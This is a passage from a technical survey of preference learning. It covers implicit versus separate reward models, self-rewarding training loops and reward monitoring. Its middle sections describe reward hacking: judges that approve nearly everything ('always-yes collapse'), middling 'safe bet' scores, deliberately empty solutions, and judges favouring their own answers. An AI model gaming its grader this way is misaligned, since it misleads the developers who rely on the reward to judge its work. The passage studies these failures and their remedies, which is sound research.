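Chen and colleagues also tried three alternatives to the DPO loss. Each gave a higher length-corrected win rate with DICE's data than with the original pairs alone, with gains of 1 to 3.7 points, compared with 5.6 for DPO. This makes it less likely that the improvement was specific to the DPO optimiser.

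Mixing old and new pairs made little difference at first. After one round on Zephyr, training on new pairs alone gave 18.9 per cent, while taking half the pairs from UltraFeedback gave 19.0. Over two rounds, the half-and-half mixture did best. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds, and they warn that the procedure can collapse if the initial model is badly trained.

They also checked the labels directly. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8 per cent of the time. A separate reward model, trained from the same starting model on the same preferences, agreed 62.4 per cent of the time, and another, trained on 555,000 preferences, agreed 65.6 per cent. The comparison probably favours the implicit reward, because the 500 pairs came from the preference data built in DICE's first round. That data pairs the highest-scoring answer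 with the lowest-scoring one, and the implicit reward is most decisive on such pairs.

### Weaker results on unfamiliar data

An earlier comparison favoured the separate reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained separate and implicit reward models on the same preferences, using two Gemma models and Mistral-7B. The two were about equal on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where the separate model was ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90 per cent. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower at worst.

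The datasets differed in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also tested changes to the prompts and the answers separately. To change the prompts, they trained scorers on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but used answers from Llama-3-8B. The implicit reward did worse than the separate reward model in both tests.

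The difference carried over to the policies. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, which gave it a length-corrected win rate of 10.1 per cent on AlpacaEval. Two more rounds on new prompts raised this to 13.9 per cent with labels from the separate reward model, but only to 11.1 per cent with labels from the implicit reward.

This is a much smaller gain than DICE achieved with the same basic idea. One likely reason is that DICE took its prompts from UltraFeedback, which its models had already trained on, while Lin and colleagues switched to a different set. DICE's length penalty and its reuse of old pairs may also have helped. The models differed too, so we can't tell from these two experiments how much each difference mattered.

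### Why wording matters so much

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the gap by giving both scorers the same starting model, preference pairs and Bradley-Terry loss, and changing only how the score was computed. A language model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, which captures much of their meaning. A separate reward model usually adds a small scoring head, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the results. The implicit reward uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead.

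Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a pair affects the score of some other answer. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed. For the scoring head, the change is proportional to

$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \big\rangle$$

where $h$ is an answer's hidden representation and the angle brackets are an inner product, which is larger when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The new answer's score rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected one's. It doesn't need to share any words with either.

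For the implicit reward, the corresponding formula compares every token of the new answer with every token of the training answers. Matching tokens push the score in the expected direction, but different tokens can push it the opposite way, especially when each would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as synonyms often are. This happens because the model's probabilities at each position must add up to one, so raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of its alternatives.

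Suppose a policy answers a question with one of four words, each with probability 0.25. Training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" raises the model's raw score for "Yes" by 1 and lowers its raw score for "No" by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the result is:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Sure | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Nope | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
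| No | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1.24 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its score has fallen and now equals that of "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove that this happens however long training continues, if the answers are single tokens and the hidden representations are fixed. On pairs of answers that never appeared in training, the implicit reward is right exactly 50 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half right. A scoring head can do better if the model represents "Sure" more like "Yes" than like "No".

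The result can be worse than a tie when answers are longer and training also changes the hidden representations, as it ordinarily does. Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. The scoring head and the implicit reward both ranked the original answers perfectly. On reworded answers, the scoring head was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 per cent of the time, because it almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

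That experiment used only eight training answers, which makes it easy to learn wording instead of meaning. The team therefore repeated the comparison on larger datasets, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For one of the chat tests, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the answers or translate them into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
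| Chat | Held-out chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The gap was largest on the second mathematics dataset, where the scoring head was almost perfect and the implicit reward was barely better than guessing. But after training on chat, the implicit reward was 10 points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain this reversal, but they suggest that wording is only one of several factors, so a scoring head isn't always the safer choice.

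Results on familiar data are also mixed. Lin and colleagues found the two scorers about equal, while Razin and colleagues found the separate reward model ahead by more than 10 points on held-out chat pairs. Razin's group again attributes the gap to wording, because new chat answers resemble the training answers more in meaning than in exact words. That gap doesn't easily fit with DICE, whose implicit reward did better than a separate reward model on the policy's own answers, though the choice of pairs may explain the difference.

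### Other explanations

Some researchers had proposed a different cause. Raising an answer's implicit reward also makes the policy more likely to write that answer, so perhaps the policy has to learn to write good answers before its implicit reward can score them correctly. That would be a disadvantage on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. Its implicit reward picked out the valid route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for the scoring head, but the model never wrote a valid route itself.

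A policy can rank answers perfectly and still almost never write a correct one, because the ranking depends on how much each answer's probability changes, not on how large it is. The paper proves that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers rises by no more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\delta = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, that factor is about 7.4, so if the chance of writing a correct answer starts at one in a billion, it can stay below one in a hundred million.

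The team ruled out two more explanations for the gap. A scoring head normally reads the representation of the finished answer, while the implicit reward also depends on representations partway through, which might be misleading. However, training a head on all the intermediate representations did not remove the gap. Dropping the reference policy from the implicit reward did not remove it either.

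A shortage of data could still add to the problem. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error in estimating the reward is at least of order $d/n$. Fitting a separate reward model that uses only a few features can reduce this to about $k \log d / n$. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 10,000 comparisons, these come to 0.1 and 0.007, ignoring constants. Razin and colleagues point out that the result depends on an unusual form of reward model and an estimation method designed for this reward. Shi and colleagues also show that the advantage can reverse. If the separate reward model is too limited to represent the true reward but the policy can represent the best behaviour, DPO does at least as well given unlimited data.

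A more recent test also favours the scoring head. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, gave reward models four answers in different styles and a prompt written so that only one style was suitable. They compared two models from the Tulu 3 family that share an 8-billion-parameter base. The model with a scoring head ordered 62.7 per cent of pairs correctly and picked the best of the four answers 39.3 per cent of the time. The implicit reward of the DPO-trained model scored 55.4 and 31.1 per cent. Guessing would give 50 and 25 per cent. Zhou and Li used the models as published, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

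A language model that is asked to judge may avoid the problem with wording. Razin and colleagues also trained a scorer that asks the language model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. In the agreement experiment, it ranked the reworded answers perfectly, as the scoring head did. So the weakness seems to come from using the probability of the answer's own tokens, not from using a language model as the scorer.

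## When do a model's own grades improve it, and when do they inflate?

A model can learn from its own grades only if it judges better than it answers. Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of questions correctly and, as judge, approves 80 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Of the answers it approves, 64 per cent are correct, so if it trains on those, it imitates answers that are better than its average output. A judge that approves 80 per cent of both kinds leaves the figure at 40 per cent, and one that favours wrong answers lowers it. If the same weights write and judge, training can also make the judge more lenient, and the reward then rises even though the answers are no better.

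### When judging is easier than answering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the 24-point improvement in this example the generation-verification gap. For a model $f$ that writes answers and a model $g$ that judges them, the gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

where $J$ is the average true quality of the answers and $f_g$ is $f$'s output after filtering or reweighting by $g$'s scores. In self-reward, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If training reproduces the filtered output with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the model improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. The gap measures the quality of the grades and $\varepsilon$ the quality of the training, and researchers can measure the gap before they train anything.

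Song's team did this on two sets of mathematics problems, sampling 128 answers to each problem and having the model judge each answer once. For small models, including Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method of judging. That fits the CREAM experiments, in which plain self-reward lowered the score of a Llama-2 model of about this size by 9 points, although CREAM used an implicit reward rather than a written judgement. Medium and large models had positive gaps when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. Using the probability of the word "Correct" as the score was less dependable, and sometimes produced no gap even at 32 billion parameters.

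Most models had no gap on factual recall, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. When the team repeated the cycle of judging and training, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on model size, and the answers became less varied. Yuan's loop ran for only three rounds, so its steady gains don't contradict this.

Some models can identify their better answers by voting, without writing any judgement. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, a 2025 paper, treats the most common answer among many samples as correct. On three test sets, this answer was correct more often than a single sample. Voting works when mistakes are scattered. A correct answer that appears in 40 per cent of samples wins easily if no wrong answer appears in more than 10 per cent. But if one wrong answer appears in 45 per cent, a large enough vote will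 almost always choose it, and training on the vote then teaches the mistake.

### Training on confidence alone

Voting rewards whatever the model already tends to produce. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse an even simpler reward of this kind, the model's own log-probability for an answer, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. In each round $t$, the current model also serves as the reference policy. Putting this reward into the exact solution from the background section gives

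$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The probabilities of the three answers from the background section, which have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, change as follows.

| Round | A (true reward 0) | B (true reward 1) | C (true reward 2) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
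| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The model becomes almost certain of A, the answer it favoured from the start and the worst of the three. If A had been the best answer, the same three rounds would have worked almost perfectly.

Fu and colleagues ask how reliably a model reaches this kind of certainty when it trains on a limited number of samples. Their main quantity is the policy condition number,

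$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's most likely answer to prompt $x$. In the example, $\kappa$ starts at 2 and falls to 1.02. It can be enormous for real text. If the most likely answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and $\kappa$ is about 38,000.

A large $\kappa$ makes a single round unreliable. Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the updated model still gives its favourite answer a probability of one half or less. Below that level, picking the likeliest token at each step can miss the likeliest answer. They prove that on some hard problems, every self-rewarding algorithm has a failure rate of at least about

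$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

after one round, where $n$ is the number of samples, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and the formula leaves out constants and some logarithms. With 100 times as many samples, this minimum failure rate falls to a tenth.

Their second result covers $T$ rounds. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

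$$\frac{a + b_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad \text{with} \quad a = c^{-1/2} \quad \text{and} \quad b_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1 + (nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. The result also requires a small $\beta$ and a model flexible enough to represent the exact solution. The term $b_T$ reflects the starting model's influence and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-reward overcomes a poor starting model.

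The formula supports a weaker conclusion, which is that extra rounds can at most halve the bound, and a poor start still weakens it through $c$. Because $c$ covers the starting model as well as the later ones, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, so $b_T$ cannot exceed $a$. For example, if $n$ is 10,000, $c$ is 0.01 and $\kappa_0$ is 100, then $a$ and $b_T$ are both 10 after one round. After three rounds, $b_T$ is down to 0.9 but $a$ is still 10.

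More importantly, the guarantee is about the model's confidence in its most probable answer, and that answer may be wrong. The run in the table counts as a success by this standard. The analysis also doesn't cover loops like Yuan's, where the model rates answers in a written judgement and can give a higher rating to an answer it assigns a low probability.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues found that rewarding a model for confidence first raised its accuracy and then lowered it, whether the reward came from voting or from any of the other confidence measures they tested. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check on the answer to a sum.) The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model, particularly on whether its confidence matched its accuracy, than on the details of training. Small training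 sets prevented the collapse.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse to wrong labels. In GRPO runs that used majority votes as labels, accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the labels had been getting less accurate before the drop. When the researchers left out the wrong labels, training stayed stable, so the optimiser could evidently learn from the correct ones. Finding the wrong labels requires the true answers, so this method can diagnose the collapse but isn't a remedy for it.

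### Two ways to raise the measured reward

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and its judge approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. The average reward is 0.55. If the share of good answers rises to 80 per cent, the reward rises to 0.76. It also rises to 0.76 if the answers stay the same and the judge starts approving 62 per cent of the bad ones, so we can't tell from the reward alone whether the answers have improved.

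With a separate, fixed reward model, only the first change is possible. With shared weights $\theta$, the gradient of the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

When a model grades its own answers, the gradient of its expected score has two parts. The first makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the second raises the scores of answers the model already writes. GRPO and PPO normally treat scores as fixed numbers, so they follow only the first part. But every update changes weights that the judge also uses, so its scoring can still drift, and nothing in the objective corrects this.

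### Always-yes collapse

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, let this happen in an experiment where they could measure the damage exactly. They trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, to follow detailed instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Before training, another model, DeepSeek-R1, had turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Command R7B wrote answers, judged them against each item, and trained with GRPO on a reward that depended on the share of items it had approved. The team tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check.

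Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 per cent to 55.1 per cent by step 400. Dash and colleagues attribute this to always-yes collapse, in which the judge approves nearly every item whether or not the answer satisfies it. One cause they give is correlated errors, meaning that the answers the model produces most easily may also be the ones it judges too confidently. The other is coupled gradients. The model and the judge share weights, so an update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, and ordinary training doesn't favour better answers over easier grading.

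Approving everything would not in itself make answers worse, because the reward has no effect on the GRPO update when all the answers to a prompt get full marks. The 19-point loss probably came from a stage when the model's judge still gave answers different scores but often scored the worse ones higher.

Soft-SVeRL adds four safeguards:

- **Labelled judging examples.** The model also trains as a judge on answers for which the correct verdict on each checklist item is known.
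- **Replay.** It trains on verdicts about its own recent answers, but only when repeated judgements mostly agree. With eight votes, six or more approvals count as a yes and three or fewer as a no. The model doesn't train on items with four or five.
- **Repeated votes.** The judge considers each item several times, which reduces the random error in the reward.
- **A penalty on approvals.** If an answer fails at least one item overall, training lowers the judge's tendency to approve any of that answer's items that received a yes vote.

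The penalty can also apply to correct approvals, since an answer that fails one item may satisfy the others. That may be why the weaker of two penalties worked better. The team trained each version for 100 steps.

| Version | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Replay added | 76.3% |
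| Eight votes instead of three | 77.0% |

Each improvement after the first version amounts to about four prompts on a test of this size, so the ranking of the versions is less certain than the overall 3-point gain. The stabilised runs were much shorter than the 400 steps over which the unprotected model collapsed, so the safeguards may only delay the collapse.

Much of the gain probably came from the labelled examples. When the team used the starting model as a separate judge, 200 steps of training left the score at 73.8 per cent, so its original judgements seem to have been of little use for improving the answers. Larger outside judges raised the score to between 84 and 85 per cent after 500 steps. Dash and colleagues' method doesn't need a second model during training, but it still needs labels from elsewhere.

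### Does a judge miss its own mistakes?

If a model's errors as a judge are correlated with its errors as a writer, it should be unusually likely to pass its own failures. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on IFEval, where a program can identify the failures. They measured how often each of twelve judges approved rubric items that an answer had failed. They then divided each judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

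On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were below 1.2, and the effect was statistically significant for only two judges. The ratios were much larger on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-5's was about 20, although 97 per cent of its verdicts overall were right. A judge that rarely passes other models' failures can have a high ratio without making many mistakes.

A high ratio might not mean that a model favours its own work. *Beyond the Surface*, a 2025 paper on measuring self-preference, points out that a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and corrects for this with outside judgements of quality. Even then, a model is likely to judge badly on questions it answered wrongly. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated this poor judgement from self-preference. They took questions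 on which a judge had given an inferior answer and measured how often it preferred that answer to a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question.

On a mathematics test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 33 per cent of its vote, but it gave other models' wrong answers nearly 5 percentage points more. It judged those questions poorly, but it didn't favour its own answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference remained after controlling for how models judged other models' wrong answers. The remainder was clearest in larger Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues say the self-preference they found also remains after controlling for difficulty, so some favouritism may be real, but on IFEval it looks small.

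Roytburg and colleagues found little sign that judges favour answers because they wrote them, which weakens one version of the correlated-errors argument. They did find that judges are unreliable on the questions they answer badly, which supports another version and is enough to misdirect self-reward training. A uniform bonus for a model's own answers would do little harm, because all the candidates in the loop come from the same model and the bonus cancels when they are compared. It would matter only if it pushed so many scores to the maximum that good and bad answers looked alike.

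These tests used judges with fixed weights. Correlated errors can explain why some grades are wrong from the start, but not why a judge gets worse during training.

### How an answer update changes the judge

Coupled gradients could explain the change. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, work out when training on answers helps the judge and when it harms it. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss for answering, and $g_J$ the gradient of a loss that measures how far the model's verdicts depart from an oracle's. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$. For a small step, the judging loss changes by approximately

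$$-\eta\,\langle g_J, g_A\rangle = -\eta\,\|g_J\|\,\|g_A\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, learning to answer also improves the judge. If it is more than 90 degrees, the judge gets worse. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and $\eta$ is 0.01. At 60 degrees the judging loss falls by about 0.005, and at 120 degrees it rises by the same amount.

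Zhu and colleagues prove both cases for sufficiently small steps. In the harmful case, suppose the inner product $\langle g_J, g_A\rangle$ is $-m$ or lower, and $B$ limits how quickly the judging gradient can change. Every step smaller than $2m/(B\|g_A\|^2)$ then increases the judging loss. Wrong grades cause this only if they distort the answer gradient enough to turn it past a right angle from the judging gradient. The proofs cover only one step on a fixed batch of answers, so they don't establish that one harmful step leads to the next. The experimental evidence that it does is a comparison in which freezing the judge greatly reduced the further damage from wrong labels after the first round.

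The team ran Yuan's loop for three rounds on a safety task, with GPT-5 as the oracle. Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers rose from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent. The two models' answers were about equally safe at the start, but Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on its own answers matched the oracle's 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. With CREAM's more cautious training, the smaller model's share of safe answers fell less but still ended at 56.4 per cent.

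Llama-3.2-3B's final scores look like always-yes collapse, in which the judge calls every answer safe. Such a judge agrees with the oracle exactly as often as the answers are safe. After three rounds, 45.4 per cent of the answers were safe and the judge agreed with the oracle on 44.4 per cent. Other mixtures of errors could produce the same figures, but collapse is the simplest explanation.

### Protecting the judge from answer updates

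To limit this damage, Zhu and colleagues reduce the part of each update that would change the judge most. Their method, Projection Decoupling Defense, uses 16 fixed questions with answers from the starting model. For each pair it computes a verdict score, which is the log-probability of the verdict "safe" minus that of "unsafe". At the start of each round, the gradients of these scores show which directions in weight space would change the verdicts. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the method replaces a proposed update $\Delta$ with

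$$\Delta' = \Delta - \alpha\, Q Q^{\top} \Delta$$

The term $QQ^{\top}\Delta$ is the part of the update that lies along the sensitive directions. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value the team used, the method removes half of that part and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. An update that would have raised a verdict score by 0.4 then raises it by about 0.2.

The team tested the method on ordinary prompts and on two sets designed to corrupt the grades. One set favoured prompts on which the judge and the oracle disagreed most. The other added short preambles that raised the model's own grades without changing the oracle's. Another model had learned to write these preambles. The table gives the share of safe answers after three rounds.

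| Model and prompts | Start | Plain self-reward | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 89.9% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary | 86.6% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 88.6% | 45.4% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, disputed prompts | 89.9% | 74.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, misleading preambles | 88.6% | 32.1% | 66.6% |

Projection prevented most of the collapse on ordinary prompts and did little harm to the stable models. But wherever plain self-reward made a model worse, the model trained with projection also ended up worse than it started.

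Part of the benefit of projection came from making smaller updates. On the disputed prompts, the team shrank Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary updates to the size of the projected ones without changing their direction. This raised the final score from 74.5 to 79.4 per cent, a little under half of the gain from projection. Removing randomly chosen directions gave a similar score, 79.9 per cent, so the choice of directions also matters. But freezing the judge altogether gave 87.7 per cent, a higher score than projection.

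The method works without oracle labels, so it can't separate good changes to the judge from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues used separate oracle labels to check what the method had removed from Llama-3.1-8B's updates in the third round. On disputed prompts, 76 per cent of the removed part (measured by squared size) would have made the judge worse and 15 per cent would have made it better. On ordinary prompts, 40 per cent would have made it worse and 45 per cent better. Full projection, with $\alpha = 1$, therefore lowered the final score on ordinary prompts to 90.5 per cent, because much of what it blocks when the grades are good is useful learning.

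The choice of the 16 questions also matters, because protecting one kind of judgement evidently does little for others. With the same safety questions as probes, projection raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by nearly 11 points on disputed safety prompts but only about 3 points on general knowledge and reasoning tasks.

### Different rewards, different collapses

Even with a reliable outside check, a model that learns to solve and judge together can find ways to score well without getting better. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming problems, using tests to decide whether each program was correct. As solver, the model earned a reward for programs that passed. As judge, it scored two of its own programs at a time and earned a reward for scores that matched the test results. Approving bad programs couldn't raise either reward, so the rewards didn't encourage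 Soft-SVeRL's always-yes collapse. *V1* describes two other kinds of collapse.

In the "safe bet" collapse, the judge gives every program a middling score. Suppose scores run from 0 for a wrong program to 1 for a correct one, and the judge's reward is one minus its error. A judge that always answers 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5 every time. If it can't tell whether a program works, guessing 0 or 1 also gets 0.5 on average, so the judge gains nothing by guessing. Singh and colleagues therefore give no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of the right value. An answer of 0.5 then gets no reward, while a guess of 0 or 1 still averages 0.5.

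The "empty solution" collapse starts when the model, acting as solver, writes empty programs. These are easy to recognise as wrong, so the model can earn high rewards for judging them. Empty programs fail the tests and earn no solving reward, but that may not be enough to discourage the model from writing them. If every program for a problem fails, the solving rewards are all equal and only the judging reward still affects training. To prevent the collapse, the team trains the judge only on pairs that include at least one correct program.

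| Collapse | What the model does | Source of the reward | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Approves nearly everything | Its own verdicts on its answers | Labelled verdicts and a penalty on approvals |
| Safe bet | Gives every program a middling score | Agreement with test results | No reward for scores far from the truth |
| Empty solution | Writes programs that are obviously wrong | Agreement with test results | Only pairs with a correct program |

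The remedies are not interchangeable. Soft-SVeRL's penalty on approvals would not stop a model from writing empty programs, and might even help the judge reject them. V1's threshold requires the correct verdict, which Soft-SVeRL has only for labelled examples.

With both remedies, training the model to solve and judge together made it better at solving. After 150 steps, it beat a model trained only to solve by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points in problems solved at the first attempt on three programming benchmarks, even though it practised on half as many solutions per problem because the other half of the budget went to judging. A version that judged one program at a time improved less, particularly on the benchmark with the largest gain.

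A model that judges programs one at a time can also give incorrect ones top scores, even when no training is involved. On one problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its 16 programs the maximum score of 10, although only four of the 16 were correct, and the program it selected was too slow to pass. When it compared programs in pairs, it selected a correct one. Singh and colleagues found that comparing answers in pairs raised the accuracy of the selected answers across their programming and mathematics tests, by up to 10 points.

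## How is reward tracked over the course of training?

A rising reward curve can reflect either better answers or more generous grading, so developers record several other quantities and compare the curves. Most of these take little extra work to measure, because training already produces the answers and probabilities they depend on. The exception is true reward, which needs a grader outside the training loop.

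### What to log

A simple way to track reward is to save a copy of the policy regularly, say every 50 steps, and have each copy answer the same held-out prompts. The prompts should stay the same because an easier batch can raise the average reward even if the policy hasn't changed.

| Quantity | How to estimate it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Average the reward model's scores on fresh answers | Whether training finds answers that the reward model prefers |
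| KL divergence | Compare the current and reference policies' probabilities for those answers | How far the policy has moved |
| True reward | Have people, an exact checker or an oracle grade a sample | Whether the answers are better |
| Answer length | Count tokens, and count answers that hit the length limit | Whether reward rises because answers get longer |
| Entropy | Average $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers | Whether the policy is losing variety |
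| Spread within a prompt | Take the standard deviation of the scores of several answers to one prompt | Whether the reward tells answers apart |

Raw reward has no natural zero. Subtracting the starting policy's average score makes the curve begin at zero, so a value of 1 means the average answer scores 1 point higher than before training. If the training code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, the two need separate curves, because a rise in reward and an equal rise in the penalty would otherwise look like a flat line.

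True reward is often the noisiest curve because it relies on graders, who score relatively few answers. A win rate near 50 per cent, measured on 500 prompts, has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 1-point drop from one checkpoint to the next could easily be noise.

Entropy and KL divergence can change by different amounts. In the three-answer example from the background section, exact optimisation at $\beta = 1$ gives a KL divergence of 0.32, but entropy only falls from 1.03 to 1.00, because the policy's most likely answer is replaced by another. At $\beta = 0.5$, the KL divergence is 0.92 and entropy falls to 0.59.

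Length curves help explain unexpected changes in other curves. *KDRL* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, plots reward, average answer length, the share of answers cut off at the length limit, and accuracy on a mathematics competition. If accuracy falls as more answers hit the limit, the model may be getting cut off before it reaches a conclusion.

When the spread within a prompt is close to zero, the answers may all be equally good, or the reward may be missing real differences between them. Reading a few of the answers will often settle which it is. (A small spread can also slow training when the reward model ranks answers correctly.)

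### Estimating the KL divergence

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every answer the model could write, so developers estimate it from samples. For an answer written by the current policy, let $s = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Three formulas are in common use, and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) compares them:

$$k_1 = s, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}s^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-s} - 1 + s$$

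Each is averaged over the sampled answers. This is what they give in the three-answer example, where the true KL divergence is 0.32.

| Sampled answer | Probability | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ have the right average, while the average of $k_2$ is slightly too high here. A small batch with many A's would give a negative $k_1$, although a KL divergence can't be negative. $k_3$ is never negative, and it varies less from sample to sample.

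A formula that estimates KL divergence well for a chart can still be a poor training penalty, because training uses its gradient. If the code differentiates $k_1$ directly, the expected gradient is zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. The expected gradient of $k_3$ is that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Only $k_2$ has the intended gradient. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), popular implementations of GRPO and similar algorithms put $k_3$ in the loss. A run's logged KL divergence can therefore be accurate while its penalty pushes the policy in a somewhat different direction than intended.

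*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers a less noisy estimate. At each position in an answer, it averages over all the tokens the model could have written next, instead of using only the one it wrote. The estimate is still correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of $k_1$. Using it during RLHF made training more stable and more often produced models with the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

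### Why plot reward against KL divergence?

A plot of reward against steps shows when a run stalls or becomes unstable, but the size of a step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and other settings. Suppose two runs reach the same reward at a KL divergence of 10, one after 1,000 steps and the other after 500. The second run looks twice as good when reward is plotted against steps, but the two curves coincide when it is plotted against KL divergence, which suggests that the second run is moving along the same path faster. If one run instead has a lower reward at the same KL divergence, more of its movement has gone into changes that don't affect the reward.

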